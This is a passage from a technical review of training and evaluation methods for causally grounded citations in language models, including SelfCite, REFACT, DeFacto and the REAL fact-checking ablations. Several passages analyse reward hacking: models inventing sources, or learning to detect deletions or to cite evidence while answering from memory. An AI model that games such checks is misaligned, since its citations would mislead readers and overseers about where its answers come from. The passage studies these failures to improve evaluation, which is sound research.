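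People seem to have a similar bias. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that users of search-based chatbots preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations raised their preference almost as much as supporting ones. But the reward models that developers use may not share this bias. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), language models acting as judges gave mixed results on the number of citations, and Skywork, the only trained reward model among them, tended to prefer answers with fewer.

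Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The study compares models at different stages of training without changing the reward, so it can't identify which reward, if any, caused the models to invent sources. Post-trained models may just be better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it can't look up will invent some. The prediction that inventions would increase most on questions about obscure sources also failed.

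The timing is also a problem for the reward explanation. In the original 12 versions, the odds of an invented reference were already 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as before it, and 17 times as high at final release. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, although developers may have chosen its examples partly because they looked well sourced. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers could train two copies of one fine-tuned model with rewards that differ only in whether they check that each reference exists.

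## SelfCite: rewarding citations by removing the cited text

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) base the reward on the model's own probabilities instead of scoring support. They hold that a citation should point to the text the model actually used. They measure use by deleting sentences from the context, as ContextCite does, and then train the model on the result.

### Necessity and sufficiency

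The reward scores the citation attached to one statement, and it has two parts:

necessity = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | full context)

Necessity is large if the model would have been unlikely to write the statement without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is close to zero if those sentences alone make the statement about as likely as the whole document does, and well below zero if they don't. When the two are added, the full-context terms cancel:

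reward = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −4 with the full context, −9 without the cited sentence and −5 with only that sentence. Necessity is −4 − (−9) = 5 and sufficiency is −5 − (−4) = −1. The reward is their sum, 4, so the statement is about 55 times as likely with only the cited sentence as with the rest of the document.

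Now suppose the log-probability without the cited sentence is −4.2 instead of −9. Necessity falls to 0.2 and the reward to −0.8, although the cited sentence supports the statement as well as before. This could happen because another passage repeats the fact or because the model learned it in training. The reward is −0.8 in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them. The earlier part of the answer also stays in the model's input, so the reward can fall because the answer has already stated the fact.

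SelfCite uses the reward only to rank alternative citations for the same statement, so a low value matters less than it might seem. Here is an invented example in which sentence 12 states the fact and sentence 90 is irrelevant. Sentence 60 repeats the fact in the middle column and is irrelevant in the last one:

| Citation | Reward if sentence 60 repeats the fact | Reward if the model remembers the fact |
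|---|---|---|
| Sentence 12 | −5 − (−4.2) = −0.8 | −5 − (−4.2) = −0.8 |
| Sentences 12 and 60 | −4.7 − (−9) = 4.3 | −4.9 − (−4.2) = −0.7 |
| Sentence 90 | −9 − (−4) = −5.0 | −5.2 − (−4) = −1.2 |

If there is a copy, citing both sentences is by far the best choice. That is useful to a reader, though it doesn't identify which copy the model used. If the model remembers the fact, all three rewards are within half a point of each other, and a slight difference in wording could decide the ranking. In this case, the highest-scoring choice includes an irrelevant sentence.

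A passage's necessity and sufficiency often differ in practice. Trinh and colleagues measured both by task accuracy on cybersecurity questions, each with six relevant passages. On Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the context, but removing it lost only 7%. They name SelfCite's reward as a case where treating attribution scores as direct evidence could mislead, though they didn't test it.

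### Selecting citations and training on them

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, which already cites sentences by number. They first used the reward without any training, in a procedure called best-of-N selection:

1. The model writes an answer with citations.
2. For each statement, it writes ten alternative citations. After removing duplicates, about five remain on average.
3. The system discards alternatives that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite only one sentence, and computes the reward for the rest.
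4. It replaces the original citation with the highest-scoring alternative and leaves the statement unchanged.

The winning citation can score only slightly higher than the original. For one statement in a summary of a report on data privacy, the scores were 0.578 and 0.547. If these are plain log-probabilities and not averages per token, the statement was only 1.8 times as likely with the winning citation's sentences alone as with the rest of the report.

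Scoring every alternative slows down each answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to write the better citations directly. They had the model answer 2,000 questions, each paired with a document. For each answer, they built a preference pair that ranked the version with the selected citations above the version with the original ones. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, which, unlike DPO, doesn't need a second copy of the model for reference and so leaves more memory for long documents.

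The reward favours long citations. Adding a sentence to a citation may help the cited text predict the statement, and removing that sentence from the rest of the context may make the statement harder to predict from what remains. Neither effect penalises irrelevant sentences. After training on the selected citations without modification, the model cited more text, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

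SelfCite fixed this with length balancing, which adds random nearby sentences to the worse example's citations if it cites fewer sentences than the better example, and removes some at random if it cites more. The model then had to learn which sentences to cite, since the number no longer distinguished the two examples. F1 on HotpotQA rose to 71.5, and the average citation length across all datasets was 106 tokens, compared with 153 without balancing.

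Training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 brought the problem back, with the average citation growing to 195 tokens and F1 dropping to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting away from the answers in the fixed training set. Generating new pairs from the updated model after each round worked better, and F1 kept rising for three rounds.

### The gains on LongBench-Cite

This table shows the average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, which measures support. The last column is for a model that learned to cite from ContextCite's output instead of LongCite's training examples:

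| | LongCite-8B | Llama-3.1-8B trained on ContextCite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before SelfCite | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| Best-of-N selection | 77.5 | 67.3 |
| SimPO | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| SimPO, then best-of-N | 79.1 | 71.5 |

SimPO training slightly outperformed best-of-N selection, without the extra computation for each answer. Both parts of the reward helped. On HotpotQA, selecting by necessity alone gave an F1 of 66.6, sufficiency alone gave 67.0, and their sum gave 68.8.

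Some of the improvement may come from citing more text. Best-of-N selection raised the average citation length from 84 to 93 tokens, and SimPO raised it to 106 even with length balancing. Lowering the limit for best-of-N from 384 to 256 tokens brought the average down to 85 and gave an F1 of 66.4 on HotpotQA, which is still 2.3 points above the starting model but only about half of the original gain.

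### Training on ContextCite labels

To avoid depending on LongCite's training examples, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer the same questions. They then used ContextCite, with 256 deletions per calculation, to find the sentences that influenced each statement in its answers.

ContextCite gives every sentence a weight, and SelfCite used a rule to turn these weights into citations. It kept sentences with a weight of at least 1.5 and merged neighbouring ones into spans. It then used a softmax to convert the weights into shares that add up to 1, and cited the highest spans until their total share reached 0.7, with a maximum of four spans. For example, three spans with weights of 4, 3 and 1.6 have shares of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, so the rule cites the first two.

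The cut-off at 1.5 can leave a statement without a citation when the document repeats a fact. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on documents with and without such repetition, and found that the annotated source received about a third as much weight when the fact was repeated. A sentence that would have had a weight of 3.6 would then have a weight of 1.2 and not be cited, and its copy could also fall below the cut-off.

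The resulting model reached an F1 of 65.7, far above the 19.7 that the same Llama model got from prompting alone. However, the average correctness of its answers fell from 71.7 to 64.6. The researchers think this happened because they didn't mix in general instruction data. Correctness was almost unchanged after SimPO, at 64.7.

ContextCite scored 68.9, below LongCite-8B's 73.8, although it measures influence most directly. Chuang and colleagues explain that ContextCite has to estimate the importance of every sentence from scratch, while SelfCite only chooses among plausible citations that a model has already written. That may be right, but the benchmark scores support, so it would also undervalue a method that finds influential text that doesn't support the statement.

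### What SimPO can teach the model

Each of SelfCite's preference pairs contains identical statements with different citations. The first statement has the same probability in both examples because the text before it is identical. Later statements can differ slightly in probability, but only because different citation numbers come before them. The pairs therefore contain almost no information about whether a statement should come from the document or from memory. Training on them makes the model report its sources more accurately without changing how much it relies on them.

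Training could still change what the model relies on as a side effect, since the same weights produce statements and citations. The correctness of LongCite-8B's answers barely changed (69.6 before SimPO and 69.8 after), but correctness doesn't measure where the answers came from.

The version trained on ContextCite labels is a partial exception, because the model also learned to imitate the answers. The researchers discarded any answer in which more than 30% of the statements had no sentence above the cut-off. This filter favours answers that depended on the document, so it could have encouraged the model to rely on the document, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

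SelfCite also does not measure whether SimPO made the citations more causally grounded. Best-of-N selection picks the candidate citation with the highest measured influence. After SimPO, the model writes citations without computing the reward, and neither the main results nor the appendices include a removal test on those citations. The F1 scores show that training on measured influence produced better-supported citations. This result is useful and suggests that support and influence often go together, but it is only indirect evidence that SimPO made the citations more causally grounded.

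One of SelfCite's failed examples shows how a citation could get a high reward without fully supporting its claim. The claim, from a summary, was that one interceptor missile works above the atmosphere and two others work inside it. The citation with the highest reward omitted the sentence on where one of those two, the SM-2 Block IV, works. If the model could produce this fact without it, removing the sentence would have made little difference to the reward, but a reader would need the sentence to check the claim. The paper doesn't report the probabilities, so this is only a guess.

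A direct test would give the same statements, preferably about invented facts, to the model before and after SimPO. It would delete the sentences each version cites and compare the resulting drops in the statements' probability with the drops from deleting random passages of equal length.

### REFACT and evidence that is enough to answer

SelfCite's citations come after the statement, so they can't influence it. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model copy facts from a long document into its reasoning before it answers, with tags around each copied piece. When asked which body of water is near George Mills's birthplace, the model copies a line saying that the footballer was born in Deptford and another placing Deptford on the south bank of the Thames, then answers "River Thames". The untrained model finds the same facts but continues reasoning and answers "Deptford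 Creek".

The model first imitates examples written by Gemini 3.1, then trains with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.1 × traceability + 0.3 × answerability

Traceability requires the copied text to come from the facts that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Answerability requires a separate model, GPT-4o, to reach the correct answer from the copied text alone. If the model answered correctly, it should get 0.7 for copying only the line about Mills's birth and the full 1.0 for copying both lines.

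Answerability resembles SelfCite's sufficiency, but it measures whether the evidence is enough for another model to answer the question. The reward has no counterpart to necessity, so a model that remembered the answer and then copied suitable evidence would earn the full reward. GPT-4o's memory can also affect the result, since it may already know that Deptford is on the Thames and then need only the line about Mills's birth.

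Training Qwen3-8B raised the F1 of its citations against the annotated evidence from 41.2 to 51.0 and reduced the number of facts it copied per answer from 22 to 7. The evidence rewards improved the answers only modestly. Average answer F1 on five datasets was 57.5 with only the format and accuracy rewards, 56.5 after adding the traceability reward, and 58.4 with all four rewards.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models rely on the context, using passages that contradict well-known facts. On questions that need one fact, Qwen3-8B gave the remembered answer 20.8% of the time before REFACT training and 13.1% after. CARE, an earlier method that also has models quote evidence as they reason, reached 14.6%. REFACT seems to make models follow their context more, but the researchers didn't run this test without the answerability reward, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from that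 reward. They also didn't check whether the model had used its own citations by altering the copied facts in its reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed.

### Other rewards that remove or hide evidence

Several recent methods reward a measured effect of the context, though none of them applies it to citations in the way SelfCite does. *LongR* (2026) rewards a model for the passages it quotes while reasoning about a long document:

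gain = (log p(quote | question, document) − log p(quote)) / number of tokens in the quote

This measures how much the question and document help to predict the quote. An obscure sentence copied word for word would score highly even if it had no effect on the answer, so the gain is better evidence of the quote's source than of its influence. *LOTAPO* (2026) is closer to SelfCite's necessity term. It replaces one of a search agent's queries and its results with a placeholder, then measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. The score is based on the correct answer rather than the one the agent wrote, and it rewards useful searches. As with any method that deletes one item at a time, two searches that find the same fact could both look useless.

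Such a score also provides no training signal in GRPO when every answer sampled for an input receives the same score. *VisExMEM* (2026), which trains a model to evaluate multimodal outputs, tested a bonus for correct decisions that depended on the selected part of an image. The bonus compares the effect of masking that part with the effect of masking a random region of the same size, which controls for the damage that any masking does. But if four correct answers to one input all select the same region and all receive a bonus of 0.6, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and the bonus cancels out. The final version of VisExMEM therefore uses a separate loss term to train the model's decisions to depend on the selected region.

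The random region matters because a model can learn to depend on text being present without depending on its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disrupting its written reasoning changed its decision. The reward had no control for content, and training didn't improve faithfulness or even the dependence it was meant to increase. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, which is a reason for caution about small gains from a single training run.

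To train a model to rely on evidence, a developer has to change what it answers when the evidence is missing. *DeFacto* (2025) does this for questions about images. When the relevant region is masked, the model earns a reward for answering "Unknown" and a penalty for guessing, and the penalty is larger if the guess is correct. Masking an irrelevant region should not change the answer. Applied to text, this would teach a model to answer "Berlin" only if a passage named Germany's capital. But the model could learn to check that such a passage is present and then answer from memory. Removing the passage would not reveal this, because the answer would change either way. Editing the passage to say "Munich" would, because a model answering from memory would still say "Berlin".

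## Fact-checkers trained and tested with their evidence removed

DeFacto taught a model to answer "Unknown" when researchers masked part of an image. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did something similar with text. They trained one fact-checking model only on claims with complete evidence, and another on each claim both with complete evidence and with its evidence missing.

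Each model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It outputs a verdict (SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO) and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. For the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", the right output might be SUPPORT with sentence 1. Because there are only three possible verdicts, it is easy to see whether removing a cited sentence changes the verdict.

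### Deleting whatever the model cited

The test, called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), works as follows:

1. Ask for a verdict and citations with all the sentences in view.
2. Delete the sentences the model cited.
3. Ask about the same claim again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four deletions.

Deng and colleagues use only claims that the full set of sentences supports or refutes. Once the evidence is removed, the model should answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. They still score accuracy against the original verdict, so a well-grounded model's accuracy should fall to zero. But on the Queen claim, Llama still answered SUPPORT after sentence 1 was removed, and cited sentence 7.

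Let *a₀* be the accuracy before any deletion, *a_r* the accuracy after *r* deletions, and *R* the total number of deletions. The three measures are

immediate sensitivity (IS) = 1 − a₁ / a₀

end-state retention (ER) = 1 − a_R / a₀

ideal offset (IO) = 1 − (a₁ + … + a_R) / R

A higher score is better for all three. The name "end-state retention" is misleading, because a high score means the model retained little of its accuracy.

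Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 at first and then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.48 after three deletions:

IS = 1 − 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.30

ER = 1 − 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.40

IO = 1 − (0.56 + 0.48 + 0.48) / 3 ≈ 0.49

The model loses 30% of its accuracy after the first deletion and 40% by the third. It still correctly gives the original verdict on 48% of the claims.

IO doesn't adjust for initial accuracy, so it favours models that are often wrong. A model that ignored every deletion would score 0.05 if its accuracy were 95%, but 0.50 if its accuracy were 50%.

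A low IS can result from poor reliance or from poor reporting accuracy. Deleting more sentences helps distinguish the two, because it will probably remove any sentence that the model used but didn't cite at first.

### Training on each claim with and without its evidence

The training method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), turns each claim into two examples:

| Input | Target output |
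|---|---|
| The claim and all the sentences | The correct verdict and the numbers of the evidence sentences |
| The claim and the sentences, minus the evidence | NOT ENOUGH INFO and no citations |

The loss adds the two together:

loss = −log P(correct verdict, evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(NOT ENOUGH INFO, no citations | claim, sentences without the evidence)

Suppose the model gives the right output a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is present, but gives NOT ENOUGH INFO a probability of only 0.05 when the evidence is missing. REAL's loss is then 0.11 + 3.00 = 3.11. Standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the 0.11 term, so it would change the model little. The 3.00 term strongly discourages the model from giving a verdict without the evidence for it, even if the verdict is true. SelfCite also used deletion, but to choose between citations for a fixed statement, whereas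 REAL changes what the model answers.

The missing-evidence example is wrong if some evidence remains in the text. This is a risk with the training data, which come from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. FEVER's annotators only had to find enough evidence for a verdict. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that volunteers later reviewed a sample of the evidence returned by competing systems and found 308 valid sets of sentences that the annotators had missed.

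Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models search each document for evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of the models selected. The model being trained learns to cite these sentences too, and the researchers delete them along with the other evidence.

### Verdicts before and after training

The researchers tested the models on FEVER and on three datasets that they didn't use for training: SciFact (scientific claims), Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. Each cell gives accuracy, IS and ER as percentages. These are the untrained models:

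| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 / 54.9 / 78.2 | 83.4 / 62.8 / 99.1 | 65.5 / 75.1 / 96.6 | 88.6 / 66.3 / 97.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 / 75.2 / 98.3 | 77.4 / 76.3 / 97.8 | 48.6 / 73.7 / 96.8 | 79.9 / 70.9 / 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 / 67.0 / 95.5 | 76.3 / 73.6 / 99.8 | 51.7 / 79.7 / 100 | 83.7 / 68.9 / 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 / 43.8 / 67.9 | 82.7 / 47.7 / 93.3 | 69.4 / 37.1 / 72.9 | 83.1 / 44.7 / 92.8 |

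And these are four versions of Llama-3.1-8B after training on FEVER:

| Training | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 96.2 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 9.8 / 15.4 | 84.5 / 3.9 / 8.1 | 87.9 / 9.2 / 18.3 |
| REAL | 95.7 / 99.1 / 100 | 89.4 / 92.2 / 100 | 74.9 / 95.6 / 100 | 88.9 / 92.6 / 100 |
| REAL without missing-evidence examples | 96.1 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 91.1 / 14.4 / 21.5 | 84.8 / 7.7 / 7.7 | 91.1 / 13.1 / 19.5 |
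| REAL without added evidence | 94.3 / 98.8 / 100 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 100 | 77.4 / 93.3 / 100 | 83.5 / 93.8 / 100 |

Standard SFT made Llama more accurate and much less sensitive to deleted evidence. On FEVER, the model lost 68% of its accuracy over four deletions before fine-tuning and 11% after. The fine-tuned model's citations had an F1 of 80.0 against the annotated evidence, slightly above REAL's 78.1, so poor citations don't explain why its verdicts hardly changed when that evidence was deleted.

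The missing-evidence examples account for almost all of REAL's effect on sensitivity. The added evidence mainly improves the citations. Without it, citation F1 fell from 70.8 to 52.7 on SciFact and from 66.7 to 41.3 on Climate-FEVER. REAL also raised the IS of Qwen2.5-7B from 53–62 to 87–99, though the researchers report no standard SFT result for that model.

Deng and colleagues state that these gains don't come at the expense of accuracy, which is true in comparison with the untrained Llama. But the closest comparison is the version without missing-evidence examples, which was more accurate than REAL on all four datasets, by 0.4 points on FEVER, about 2 points on SciFact and Check-COVID, and 10 points on Climate-FEVER.

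Most of that 10-point loss probably comes from abstentions, which always count as errors because every test claim has a definite verdict. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several articles, so its evidence may be harder to recognise. Some of the lost verdicts may also have come from memory, in which case REAL should have abstained.

### Why standard training did so badly

The researchers left out FEVER's own NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so the standard SFT model apparently never saw that answer during training. It learned from many thousands of examples that the verdict is always SUPPORT or REFUTE. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) likewise notes that training only on answers with sufficient evidence gives a model no signal to abstain.

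The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning to cite makes a model rely less on its evidence. A model that no longer abstains will give a verdict after the deletion even if it used the deleted sentences when they were present. After four deletions on FEVER, the model was still right on about 86% of claims, much better than guessing, so it could reach most verdicts from memory, from the wording of the claim or from the remaining text.

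A fairer baseline would include the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims and would probably fall between standard SFT and REAL. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences and phrases from the evidence and asked people whether the rest was still enough. They tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets, two of which include a "not enough info" label. The classifiers detected missing evidence only 21% of the time when the deleted phrase was an adverbial, and 63% when it was part of a date. Training that contrasted complete with incomplete evidence improved detection by up to 17.8 F1 points.

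Models thus seem to learn something from paired examples that they don't learn from a "not enough info" label alone. But REAL's lead of 80 to 90 points in IS over standard SFT probably overstates how much more they learn.

### What an unchanged verdict can mean

Deng and colleagues report that on SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after the first deletion but less than 1% after the fourth. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that untrained models rely more on their memory than on the evidence, because a verdict that came from memory alone shouldn't depend on how many sentences of evidence are left.

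The gradual fall looks more like a model using the next-best evidence, which may still be good. The model may instead give a remembered verdict, but only while some relevant-looking text remains. The FEVER results more strongly suggest memory, since Llama kept 32% of its accuracy there after four deletions and GPT-4o-mini kept 22%. The researchers acknowledge that leftover evidence makes the two explanations hard to separate.

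REAL's near-perfect scores are also less impressive because deleting the model's citations sometimes left annotated evidence in place. On Climate-FEVER, the model gave the right verdict on 74.9% of claims, and on 68.7% of claims it also cited at least one annotated sentence. On the other 6.2%, its verdict was right but it cited no annotated sentence, so deleting its citations left all the annotated evidence in place. Yet afterward, the model was right on only 3.3% of all claims.

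So on at least 46% of those claims, the model abandoned a correct verdict even though all the annotated evidence was still there. It may have depended on the unannotated sentences it cited, but a good fact-checker would have found the remaining evidence and kept its verdict, which would have lowered its FAE score.

### Learning to abstain

The evaluation also closely resembles the training, since both remove evidence sentences and the desired output is then NOT ENOUGH INFO without citations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far a deletion score can rise without any change in a model's normal behaviour. They took a film-review classifier whose explanations highlight the most important words, and added a detector that lowers the classifier's confidence when those words are missing.

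Deletion lowered confidence by 0.89 on average, up from 0.18, although the predictions and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it.

Deng and colleagues' training rewards a model for recognising the signs of a deletion, although they built no such detector. If the remaining sentences kept their original numbers, for example, a gap in the numbering would be a sign. REAL's success on three new datasets makes it unlikely that the model learned a quirk of FEVER, but this kind of cue would work on those datasets too. A simple control would be to delete the same number of uncited sentences, which should leave the verdict unchanged, but the researchers don't report one.

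They offer some evidence from inside the model. They recorded its final-layer activation just before it wrote the verdict. They then measured how far each deletion moved that activation towards its value when the model judged the claim from general knowledge. On SciFact, the alignment between the two activations rose from 0.427 to 0.456 in the untrained model and stayed near 0.430 after REAL training. They interpret this as REAL preventing the model from falling back on memory. But the activation at that point also reflects the verdict the model is about to write, so the steady alignment may show only that the trained model was about to write NOT ENOUGH INFO.

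A model can also learn to abstain more often without using evidence better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a pair of models trained through preference optimisation to answer only from retrieved documents. Training raised the larger model's rate of correct abstention from 57% to 90%, but the model then attempted only 43% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 25%. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it also accepts answers from memory. REAL shows nothing this severe, although its loss on Climate-FEVER may be a milder case.

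A system can become more cautious without any change to its model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a program that checks a model's reply and replaces the verdict with "not enough information" unless the model rated at least one passage as matching that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Such a rule could improve a system's FAE scores even if the model still drew its verdicts from memory.

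### Whether altered evidence would flip the verdict

If someone edited the sentence about Queen to say that the band formed in Manchester, the verdict should change to REFUTE. As with DeFacto, a model that had learned only to check that such a sentence is present could still answer from memory, and it would get full marks on FAE.

REAL's training does little to prevent this. It deletes evidence sentences but never edits them, and the claims FEVER labels as true are also true in the real world, so the model's memory and the evidence usually agree. Deng and colleagues didn't test altered evidence either.

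The Wikipedia revisions that Schuster and colleagues collected would make a suitable test. One revision raises total Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old version supports the claim that Toyota sold fewer than 5 million, and the new version refutes it. A classifier trained on FEVER often missed such changes, so REAL's training data alone can't be expected to teach a model to detect them.

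Untrained language models often follow altered evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence that the researchers had rewritten to contradict the truth. Llama3-8B abandoned its verdict on 70% of the claims it had judged correctly every time without evidence, and DeepSeek-v3 on 28% of its own.

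Sun and colleagues count these changes as failures because the verdicts became false. But the changes would be correct for a fact-checker that is supposed to judge claims only by the documents supplied. REAL is meant to be that kind of fact-checker, so testing it with edited sentences would be fair. The test would also show whether REAL preserves Llama's existing tendency to follow the text it is given.

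### Citing a link without following it

*CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines both deletion and alteration of evidence. It studies a model with 27 billion parameters that answers questions about a crystal from a written description, which includes a list of the atoms near a given site. The model writes out its reasoning, citing entries from this list, and then answers.

The researchers counted the cited entries in 1,900 responses, then masked the list and asked the model again. Masking turned a right answer into a wrong one more often when the model had cited more entries, though the correlation was modest at 0.295 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.342).

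This is weaker evidence of causal grounding than it seems. Masking can only break an answer that was right, and it broke at least 89% of those, since accuracy fell from 37.7% to 4.0%. The correlation may therefore mostly show that the model cites more entries when it answers correctly. The researchers also masked the whole list, not just the cited entries. They caution that their checks don't rule out post-hoc rationalisation or verify each step of the reasoning.

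The researchers ran a more revealing test on an earlier version of the model, which had not yet learned to write out its reasoning. Each description contained four lists of neighbouring atoms, each giving a different answer, and a link that identified the relevant list. The model copied the link into its output in 97% of cases, always correctly. But when the researchers changed only the link, so that it identified a different list, the model gave the same answer in 95.6% of pairs. The link therefore had almost no influence on the answer, even though the model cited it accurately.

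Wu and colleagues then trained the underlying base model on 31,689 questions of this kind, using other materials. The trained model answered 99.8% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 32.3% for the earlier model. Deleting the link reduced its accuracy to 23.4%, below the 27.0% achievable with the best shortcut they tried. When they redirected the link, the model repeated its answer in only 0.11% of pairs.

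The training examples contained answers but no written reasoning. Rewarding right answers was enough because the four lists gave different answers, so the model could do well only by following the link. The researchers note that this was one training run on one type of question, and that the training and test questions had the same design. The two models also had different training histories, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any single part of the training.

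REAL could use this design by adding a third version of each claim, with the evidence edited to reverse its meaning and the opposite verdict as the target.
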